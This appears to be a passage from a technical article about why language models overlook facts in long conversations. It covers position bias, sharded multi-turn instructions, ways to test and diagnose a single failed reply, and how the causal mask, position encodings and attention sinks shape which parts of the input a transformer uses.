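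Diagnosing a single bad reply requires the exact input the model received for that reply. If the message about lime plaster isn't there, the system's logs should show where it was lost. A note about that conversation is not enough unless it contains the fact itself, because memory systems rewrite what they store. In one of the medical tasks in *BioMem*, the share of A-MEM notes with claims unsupported by the source rose from 12% to 44% as the system revised them.

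If the message is in the input, the next step is an oracle run, in which the model receives only that message and the question about paint. If the model still recommends acrylic, it probably lacks the knowledge needed to answer. Testing whether position was the reason, by moving the message around in the conversation, is worthwhile only if the model now recommends a breathable paint.

### A test plan for one fact

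A small experiment can combine the strengths of these studies. The fact to be recalled is that a homeowner's walls are lime plaster, and the final question is always which paint to buy.

The tester first assembles two histories, of 25,000 and 100,000 tokens, from renovation sessions that don't mention walls or paint. The tester then makes five versions of each history, ten inputs in total, with the message about the plaster at the beginning, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or just before the question. The assistant's reply to the message should be short and shouldn't repeat the fact. The rest of the history stays the same in every version. If the sessions have dates, the message takes the date of its new place.

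One control input is the longer history without the message, which corresponds to the closed-book run of a document test. The other is the message and the question alone, which corresponds to the oracle run.

In the updated version, the homeowner says at the beginning that the walls are modern plasterboard, then corrects this to lime plaster in one of the four later places. With two lengths, this adds eight inputs, for a total of 20. The direction of the correction matters because if it went from lime plaster to plasterboard, acrylic would be the right answer, and a model that ignored both messages would get full marks.

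To measure a model's bias in general, the tester would repeat the test with, say, 200 different facts and questions, which takes 4,000 replies. A judge marks each reply yes or no for whether it takes the fact into account. The judge should see only the fact and the reply, not the history. If 10% of these marks change between two places in the history, the paired standard error of the difference in recall is 2.2 percentage points.

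| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High accuracy in all five places at both lengths | No sign of position bias for facts of this kind |
| High at both ends, lower in the middle | Lost in the middle |
| Rising steadily towards the question | Recency |
| Similar in all places, but lower in the longer history | An effect of length, not of position |
| Low everywhere, but high with the message alone | Trouble picking the fact out of a conversation, wherever it is |
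| Low even with the message alone | The model lacks the knowledge, or the scoring is too strict |
| High without the message | The default answer is already right, so the question tests nothing |
| Lower with the outdated statement than without it, at the same place | The old version interferes with the new one |

Comparing the two lengths also helps separate the effect of distance from that of relative position. The beginning of the shorter history and the three-quarter point of the longer one are both 25,000 tokens from the question. If accuracy falls with distance in both histories and is about equal at these two points, distance is the better explanation. If accuracy is similar at the beginnings of both histories and lower at the three-quarter point, being at the beginning matters more than distance.

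If the assistant retrieves parts of the history, the tester should also record whether each final prompt contained the message. Accuracy could be higher for messages closer to the question because either the model or the search is biased towards recent text, and the tester couldn't tell which from the replies alone.

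## Telling position bias apart from other failures in conversation

The test plan for the plaster message keeps the assistant's replies short and identical in every version, but in an ordinary chat the model writes those replies itself. Suppose the homeowner had asked about paint in turn 5, before mentioning the plaster, and the assistant had suggested acrylic. If it suggested acrylic again in turn 62, the homeowner couldn't tell from the reply whether the model had overlooked the plaster message in turn 9 or repeated its own earlier advice.

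*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' performance drops by an average of 39% when a user spreads the same information over several turns instead of giving it all in one. Most of this drop seems to have causes other than position bias, though the two are easy to confuse because the facts end up in different places in the history.

### One instruction in five pieces

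One of their maths problems is to work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60/12 = 5 hours. A model that ignored the melting would calculate 60/20 = 3 hours.

The sharded version, which reveals the instruction over several turns, has five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four give the details: the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The overall aim always comes first, and the remaining pieces make sense in any order.

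GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces, and the researchers checked and edited the results by hand. GPT-4o mini then played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and phrasing it conversationally. The model under test wasn't told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. A model could therefore answer after every turn and needed to be right only once, which, if anything, inflates the sharded scores.

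Laban and colleagues compared this with two single-message conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original instruction. In the concatenated condition, it received all the pieces as a list, which tests whether the splitting lost information or made the wording harder to understand. They ran 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, ten times in each condition. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 100:

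| Condition | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths | Table captions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 54.8 | 31.2 |
| Concatenated | 95.7 | 94.9 | 98.1 | 89.3 | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| Sharded | 68.1 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 64.3 | 46.2 | 24.9 |

Over all models and tasks, concatenated scores were about 95% of full scores, so the new wording did little harm. Sharded scores were 39% lower than full scores in relative terms, equivalent to falling from 90 points to 55. The drop ranged from 34% to 50% depending on the model, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

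### Less able or less consistent

A model could lose 39% because it can no longer solve some problems at all, or because it now solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores S for each instruction and calculated

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S
unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Average aptitude was 16% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition, while unreliability was 112% higher. The best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart in sharded conversations.

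The split between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how the two are calculated. Four of the six tasks mark each answer as simply right or wrong. If a model gets a problem on these tasks right in two to eight runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A model that went from ten correct runs to three would therefore show no loss of aptitude, even though it now usually fails. The figures do show that models can often still solve the problem in a sharded conversation, so they can usually access the information they need.

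Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all deliberate randomness from word choice, reduced unreliability with full instructions to 6.8 points for GPT-4o mini and 2.8 for GPT-4o, but left around 30 points in sharded conversations. Tiny differences in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, so one successful rerun after a change to the history is very weak evidence of what caused the failure.

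### Answering too soon

Models often answered before they had the facts. After the opening piece of the snowball problem, a model might assume that Jay needs 100 snowballs and work out an answer, when it would do better to ask. On the code and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since a model may attempt some kinds sooner than others.

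Laban and colleagues' comparison of short and long replies is better controlled, because they ranked each model's ten conversations on the same instruction by reply length. On code, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. Shorter replies also did better on every other task except tool calls. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

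Answers also became bloated as the model revised them. The final attempts in sharded conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for a single message, probably because models kept adding to an early draft when they should have started again.

These failures can occur without position bias. A model that gave every turn equal weight would still do badly if one turn contained its own wrong guess.

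### How much position could explain

The drop appears even in conversations too short to have a middle. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions and split each into between two and eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both became much less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. With two pieces, one is at the beginning of the conversation and the other is at the end. If losing information in the middle were the main cause, the drop should have been small with two pieces and grown as the number of pieces increased.

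Two remedies that repeat the user's messages give a rough upper limit. Recap adds a final turn that restates everything the user has said. Snowball, which has nothing to do with Jay's problem, repeats all the user's earlier messages in every new turn. These are the average scores on code, database queries, tool calls and maths:

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
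| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A recap puts every fact in the latest message, so none of them is poorly positioned any more. Yet recap recovered only about half of the difference between the sharded and concatenated scores, so the position of the user's facts can account for at most about half of the drop in these two models. It probably accounts for less, because recap also gathers the facts into one list and gives the model another attempt.

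Snowball is the more practical of the two because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. Laban and colleagues say it recovers 15% to 20% of the lost performance. By their scores, GPT-4o falls within that range at 18%, but GPT-4o mini regained 31%. They advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result, which also removes the model's old replies from the context.

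Sharding did no harm in a seventh task, translation. The user supplied two more German sentences per turn, and the model had to translate everything so far. GPT-4o mini scored 41.7 with the whole text at once and 42.1 over several turns. The final translation had to include the sentences from the first turn, so spreading material over turns doesn't by itself make a model neglect it. But new sentences didn't change the translation of the old ones, so the model could copy its earlier translation and add to it.

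### The one direct look at position

In the summary task, the model had to cite its sources, so the citations show which turns it drew on. The user supplied two documents per turn, and the model updated its summary each time. In the second turn, 48% of citations went to documents from turn 1 and 49% to those from turn 2. By the eighth turn, 20% went to documents from turn 8 and only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3, compared with about 12% per turn if the model had used all turns equally. The model also cited documents from the first turn more than those from the middle turns, so the pattern resembles the "lost in the middle" effect.

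Documents were assigned to turns at random, so those in turn 2 should have been as useful on average as those in turn 8. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between naturally early and late messages. But the model had rewritten its summary six times since turn 2, and any of those revisions could have dropped a document's citation, for instance to stay within the 300-word limit. So the imbalance may come from repeated editing as well as from how the model read its input. Laban and colleagues also report that the effect was weaker in more capable models.

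### Moving the melting snowballs

The snowball problem could be a cleaner test because the wrong answer shows which fact the model missed. An answer of 3 hours means the model ignored the melting. If it answered 3 hours and 20 minutes, it probably accounted for the melting but took the rate to be 2 snowballs an hour, which is a reasoning mistake.

In a live conversation, moving the melting fact would change more than its position. If it came last, the model would probably already have answered "3 hours" and would have to change its mind. If it came earlier, there would be no such answer to overcome. The tester should therefore write the assistant's replies in advance, using a neutral "Noted" each time, and let the model write only the last one. A separate final message should ask for the answer, so that the melting fact is never part of the request itself. After the opening question, the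 four versions would be:

| Melting fact in | Order of the facts |
|---|---|
| Turn 2 | melting, sister, rate, target |
| Turn 3 | sister, melting, rate, target |
| Turn 4 | sister, rate, melting, target |
| Turn 5 | sister, rate, target, melting |

Turn numbers here count only the user's messages. All versions contain the same words, so a difference in how often the model answers 3 hours would be due to the position of the melting fact. Five short messages are too few to challenge a current model, so the tester would put the same amount of unrelated chat between them in every version. The original problem may also be in the model's training data, so the tester could change the numbers, for example to 24 snowballs an hour, with 3 melting every 20 minutes and a target of 90. The answer is then 6 hours, or 3 hours and 45 minutes if the model ignores the melting.

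To compare the effect of position with the influence of an earlier answer, the tester would run all four versions again, changing only the assistant's last written reply so that it gives the answer that ignores the melting. If accuracy fell by the same amount in all four, the model would be relying on the earlier answer regardless of where the fact appeared. One problem can only illustrate this, and a real test would need a few hundred, each with a fact whose omission leads to a recognisable wrong answer.

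### Replacing what the assistant said

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a study from September 2026, used the same six tasks to test how much harm the assistant's own replies do. It also provides newer figures for the drop itself. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost between the full and sharded conditions, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
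| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The problem had therefore shrunk in the best of these models but not disappeared. Comparing Luna directly with the 2025 results of Laban and colleagues would exaggerate the progress, because the new set-up was easier. GPT-4o lost 28 points in their experiments but only 19 in the new study. It is fairer to compare Luna with GPT-4o within the new study, where the difference is 5.6 points.

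The researchers then took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, which is small compared with the drop, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores for tool calls rose by 22.3 points, while those for code fell by 13.3, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded after the change, and 15% of the successful ones failed.

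Some of those reversals are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of their most influential single-turn replacements twice more at a temperature of zero, 17 didn't give the same kind of result each time. Rerunning the failed conversations with nothing replaced would show how many recover anyway.

Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the history, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers repeated the neutral text until it had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 6.9 points and the long one by 6.8. The improvement therefore came from removing the content of the replies, with no visible effect from their length. These conversations were fairly short, however, so length could still matter in a history of 100,000 tokens.

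Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran a simpler comparison on 48 of the maths problems. At each turn, the model received either the whole history or only the user's messages. GPT-4o mini solved 33 problems with its own replies in the history and 43 without them. Mistral-7B went from 3 to 17. Llama 4 Scout went from 41 to 46, a difference that could be due to chance.

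This is relevant to position bias because the user's facts were still in separate messages, in the same order. GPT-4o mini solved 90% of the problems this way, close to its 88% on complete maths problems in 2025. The prompts and the selection of problems differed, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that spreading a few facts over four to nine messages had little effect on the model's accuracy once its own replies were removed.

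### One assistant turn at a time

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* also tested whether a reply's distance back in the conversation matters. The researchers chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one assistant reply at a time with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model regenerate all its later replies. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Averaged over conversations, 32% of the replacements helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm.

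The benefit of replacing a bad reply was almost unrelated to how many turns separated that reply from the final request (correlation −0.005). A bad reply from early in the conversation could do about as much damage as a recent one. If these models mostly ignored distant turns, replacing a distant reply should have had little effect.

A near-zero correlation between a reply's distance and the effect of replacing it doesn't prove that position is irrelevant, because correlation measures a steady rise or fall and can miss a U-shape. If replacing replies at five successive distances raised the score by 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30 points, the correlation would be exactly zero. An early reply also has more chances to affect the final answer, because the model builds later replies on it. An error from turn 2 could reach the final answer through turns 4 and 6 even if the model no longer used turn 2 itself.

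The experiment provides even weaker evidence about the user's turns, because the researchers never replaced or moved them. A model could be equally sensitive to its own replies at every distance and still overlook a user's passing remark about lime plaster. To test for this, researchers would have to replace the user's messages one at a time, as Fan and colleagues did to calculate treatment effects for CPD, or move them while keeping the rest of the history fixed.

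### When the request is unclear

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. Training rewards models for giving helpful answers over repeatedly asking questions, so a model given a vague request makes a reasonable guess about what a typical user would mean. When the user adds another detail without objecting, the model may take this as approval of its guess. This could also explain some generic replies.

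Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and complete instructions. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
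| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper lists a full score of 92.7 for GPT-5.2, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss in each case. It read the same turns in the same order as the assistant would have, so the facts could be found where they were. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a jumbled presentation can't explain the drop.

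The improvement is weaker evidence about intent. The rewritten request gathers all the facts in one message, as a recap does, and removes the assistant's earlier replies. One of the rules tells the mediator to take facts only from the user and ignore what the assistant said. The result would therefore look much the same if the model's main problem were relying on its own wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also argue against forgetting as the cause, because the memory system Mem0 raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. But Mem0's weak results on LoCoMo and LongMemEval suggest that it often fails to supply the right facts, so the small gain may not rule out forgetting.

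They argue on theoretical grounds that larger or better-trained models can't close the gap, because part of what the user means is missing from the conversation. That may well be true of real users who leave things out. But it doesn't fit the final turn of a sharded conversation, because the user has supplied every fact by then. Models given the same pieces in one message do nearly as well as they do with the original instruction.

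Newer results also make a fixed gap unlikely. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split questions that require facts from several documents and gave the models a search system. Over several turns, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 F1 points and Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7. These tasks are different, but the results show that a model can lose very little.

Their study also shows that information can be lost before it reaches the model. BM25, a search method that matches words, placed 45.6% of the supporting passages among its top five results when given the original question, but only 18.6% when given the concatenated pieces, which mean the same thing. Phrases such as "that person" don't confuse a reader, but they give BM25 no useful words to match. Even when the system had found all the supporting passages in both conditions, answers were still 11.6 points worse in the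 sharded conversations, so better searching would not have solved the whole problem.

### How much of the history a reply needs

In a sharded conversation, the final answer depends on nearly every message from the user, which is unusual in real chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, first released in February 2026, examined 350 conversations that people had with chat assistants and found that 36.4% of the user's messages after the first could be answered without any of the history. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on something earlier, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and the remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail.

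They then had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared the replies with those based on the full history. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary gave similar or better quality for three of the four models, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Keeping only the user's messages gave somewhat worse replies, and removing the whole history gave much worse ones.

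Distant turns still matter. An assistant that kept only the latest exchange would recommend acrylic in the bathroom conversation every time, because the plaster would no longer be in its input. Such cases are too rare to affect an average much, especially in this sample, where conversations had only five to ten exchanges. The study shows that a model can ignore most of the history and still seem good, which is why position bias can go unnoticed.

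The researchers also found what they call context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one case, a user who had received code for plotting data with one method asked for another, and the model kept a setting that suited only the old method. A language model that checked GPT-5.2's replies flagged this kind of problem in 14% of turns.

One experiment tested whether length alone caused the problems by replacing the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All the flagged problems in the three most common categories disappeared. This was almost bound to happen, because the model can't carry over old code that is no longer in the conversation. The test confirms that the unwanted material came from the earlier replies, but it doesn't show that the new replies were correct or that length itself did no harm.

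### Declines over dozens of turns

Several causes of failure grow together as a conversation gets longer. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, the user gave one standing instruction in the first turn. Accuracy in following it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth. Each turn moved the instruction further back, lengthened the conversation, and added another reply that might have broken the instruction.

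Şenol tested three models on conversations of 100 turns in which the user reported changes, for example to a warehouse's stock, and asked a question each time. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current stock instead of the history, accuracy from turn 21 onwards was between 65% and 71%. The summary removes the long history, the model's earlier mistakes and the work of tracking every change, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the drop.

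The failures were also hard to detect by repeating a message. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated replies to the same message became slightly more alike. If someone reruns the paint question ten times and gets acrylic every time, they still can't tell from that whether the model took the walls into account.

### Finding the cause of one failure

The following procedure applies to a single bad reply, such as the one about acrylic. Because replies vary so much between runs, the tester should run the unchanged conversation 20 times, then run it 20 more times after each change to the input. If the reply is wrong 16 times out of 20 before a change and 6 times after it, the change very likely helped. A fall from 16 to 13 could easily be due to chance.

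| Check | Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the fact in everything the user wrote | It isn't there | Missing information, which the assistant should have asked for |
| Look for it in the exact input the model received | It is in the chat but not in the input | The product cut or summarised the history, or its search missed the fact |
| Send only the fact and the final question | Still wrong | The model lacks the knowledge, or the question is unclear |
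| Replace the assistant's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length | Now usually right | The model's own earlier errors |
| Keep the neutral replies and move the fact to just before the question | Now usually right | Position |
| Put the fact back and remove unrelated turns evenly from before and after it | Now usually right | Length |

The order of the checks matters because moving the plaster message to the end would also help a model that was repeating its own earlier advice. The message would then look like a correction, so anyone who started with this check could blame position for an earlier error. Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones first rules this out. The replacement can also remove something useful, such as a draft the user wanted to improve, so the final question has to make sense without the original replies.

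If moving the fact and shortening the history both help, the model probably has a position bias that appears only in long histories. If neither helps, but the model answered correctly when given only the fact and the question, it may be using something else in the user's messages instead of the fact, such as an outdated statement about the walls.

Position bias can also cause the earlier error. Suppose the model overlooked turn 9 when it wrote turn 30 and said the walls were plasterboard. By turn 62 it would be repeating its own mistake, and neutral replies would fix the result without showing how the mistake arose. The procedure should therefore start from the first reply that got the walls wrong. Finding that reply can also help repair the conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews research finding that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often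 fix an error once told where it is.

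## Why the transformer's design favours the ends of its input

If moving the plaster message to just before the final question fixes the reply, the transformer's design may be part of the reason. A small calculation shows that the causal mask and the residual connection can favour both ends of an input even when attention doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose an input has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to token 1 and half to itself, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three tokens.

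By the second layer, the vectors at positions 2 and 3 are already mixtures. Token 3 again draws a third from each position, but the vector at position 2 is now half token 1, and the vector at position 3 is a third token 1. The total share of token 1 is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61

Doing this for every token amounts to multiplying the matrix of attention weights, M, by itself. Each row shows how much one token draws from tokens 1, 2 and 3:

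| | M (one layer) | M² (two layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11/18, 5/18, 2/18 |

The last row matters most because the model predicts the next word from the last token's vector. After two layers, that vector draws 0.61 from token 1, 0.28 from token 2 and 0.11 from token 3. Token 3 never attended more to token 1 than to the other positions, but token 1's share grew because the vectors at positions 2 and 3 also contained its content after the first layer. A third layer raises that share to 0.79, so the mask alone produces primacy.

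### What the residual connection adds

Because of the residual connection, each token also keeps some of its own content. The simplest way to represent this is to average M with the identity matrix I, in which every token draws only on itself:

| | N = (I + M)/2 (one layer) | N² (two layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 7/16, 9/16, 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 23/72, 17/72, 32/72 |

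After two layers, token 3 draws 0.32 from token 1, 0.24 from token 2 and 0.44 from itself, which is a U-shape. The one-half is arbitrary, though, and the result depends on it. If attention supplies a share λ of each layer's output, the matrix becomes (1 − λ)I + λM, and the last row changes as follows:

| Attention share λ | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
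| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The shape depends on the total amount of mixing over all layers. With λ at one half, the U-shape disappears by the fourth layer, and after 24 layers almost all the influence comes from token 1. With λ at 5%, 24 layers give nearly the same U-shape as two layers did before.

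A three-token example also makes the recency peak look wider than it is. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that with even attention and a moderate amount of mixing, influence falls at every step from the first token to the second-last and rises only at the last. In the bathroom conversation, the peak is one token in 10,000, and that token is part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. So the residual connection alone can't explain why a model would make better use of the last message or document.

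### Encodings that favour nearby tokens

Position encoding can widen the peak. ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which the open models BLOOM and MPT use, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. If the penalty halves a token's weight with each step back, token 3 draws 4/7 from itself, 2/7 from token 2 and 1/7 from token 1. The last row is then:

| Set-up | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
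|---|---|---|---|
| No residual connection, 2 layers | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| λ = 0.5, 2 layers | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| λ = 0.5, 4 layers | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| λ = 0.5, 6 layers | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The same three components can produce recency bias, a shallow U-shape or primacy bias, depending on depth. Without the residual connection, the middle has a slight advantage.

Rotary encoding has no built-in penalty for distance, but it can still favour nearby tokens. For example, a head might rely on one of the slowest pairs of numbers, which turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. If the query and key point the same way before rotation, their score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them afterwards. Turn 9 is about 8,300 tokens before the end of the bathroom conversation, so the angle is 0.83 radians and its cosine is 0.67. A score of 5 would fall to about 3.4,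 and the token's weight relative to the others would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

That is a noticeable handicap, but it arises only if the query and key are nearly aligned to begin with and the head uses that speed. Newer models often have much slower pairs, and at a hundredth of the speed the cosine would stay above 0.999 over the whole conversation. In a current model with a long context window, rotary encoding may therefore cause recency bias within a chat of this length, but it does not necessarily do so.

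### Attention sinks

Trained models don't spread their attention evenly. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token in a typical prompt. This token is usually a beginning-of-text marker, which carries no information about the prompt.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens attention sinks. Its explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first ones. The discovery came from attempts to run models on endless text while keeping only a window of recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, this worked until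 the first few tokens dropped out of the window, when perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens returned perplexity to its earlier level.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the attention heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so with natural text and 91% with random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on meaning. No head did so when the input was a single token repeated throughout. The causal mask was the same in all three cases, so it can't fully explain the sink.

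Attention sinks also depend on training. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. They did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink in Llama-2-7B emerges abruptly around the second layer, exactly where the first token's vector becomes unusually long.

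A sink can be useful because the first token's value vector is very short, so attending to it changes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. Attending to the marker in effect switches the head off. They argue that sinks protect deep models from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes all the vectors alike. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more without the marker than with it.

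The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several other explanations, including one in which the sink adds the same fixed amount to every token's output. Sinks also occur outside transformers. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token, growing with depth, in Mamba, a design that processes text through a running state instead of softmax attention.

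Strong attention to a meaningless marker doesn't help a message from turn 1, so an attention sink is different from primacy, though the two are easy to confuse. The sink also doesn't directly favour turn 50 over turn 9. If it receives 80% of a head's attention weight, all the other tokens share the remaining 20% in the same proportions as they would without it.

### Why attention weight is poor evidence of use

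The first problem with diagnosing the acrylic reply from the last token's attention to "lime plaster" is that a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "plaster" has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2. The sink contributes 0.08 and "plaster" contributes 0.10, although an attention chart would show the sink as 16 times as strong.

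*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that including the attention sink made the set of most-attended tokens much less coherent. Even without the sink, the highest attention weights were an imperfect guide.

The second problem comes from the model's many layers. By the tenth layer, the vector at "towel rail" may contain information about the walls that it picked up in the third. The last token could then get information about the plaster from "towel rail" without attending to "plaster".

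Researchers have argued since before chat models about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, the weights often showed no correlation with the gradient measures, and very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of how important each input is. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in every case. Most of these experiments used small classifiers with a single attention layer, where attention ought to be easier to interpret than in a model with dozens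 of layers.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried to change the behaviour of four small language models by changing their attention. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama, may have got worse in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and changed in both directions in the fourth model.

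This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In absolute terms, the average weight rose only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise five tokens back but looked for its effects at 40 to 90 tokens. Commas are also not evidence in the way that "lime plaster" is. Still, none of this work supports inferring what a model used directly from an attention chart. The treatment-effect test remains the better check, including for a trace that relied on attention to find its sources.

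### Wu and colleagues: the mask as a graph

The three-token calculation is a small case of the theory in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The theory represents tokens as points, with an arrow from *j* to *i* if token *i* can attend to token *j*. Information travels along the arrows, one step per layer. The first token has a route to every other token, and the number of routes from it grows quickly with depth.

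They assume a model made only of attention layers, with limits on the size of its weights. Softmax then keeps every permitted attention weight above some small number ε, and the share of token *j* in any later token's vector after t + 1 layers is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

with C below 1. For every token except the first, this goes to zero as the layers increase, so all influence eventually collapses onto token 1. If each token can see only a fixed window of recent tokens, the collapse still happens, but more slowly.

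The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, and at realistic depths the bound can rule out very little. Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of scores of about 5.7 in Gemma. With that spread, ε could be as low as 1/300 of an even share in a conversation of 10,000 tokens. With 32 layers, the bound would then guarantee only that the share of a token in turn 9 is below about 99%.

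With a distance penalty of *m* per token, the influence of a token at distance *x* is proportional, up to constant factors, to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) is the number of routes. The routes multiply with distance while the penalty grows, so influence peaks at a distance of roughly t/(eᵐ − 1). For 32 layers and a penalty of 0.01, that is about 3,100 tokens back. More layers move the peak towards the beginning, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. A single peak at an intermediate distance is a hill, the opposite of a U-shape, which is also what the three-token example gave without the residual connection.

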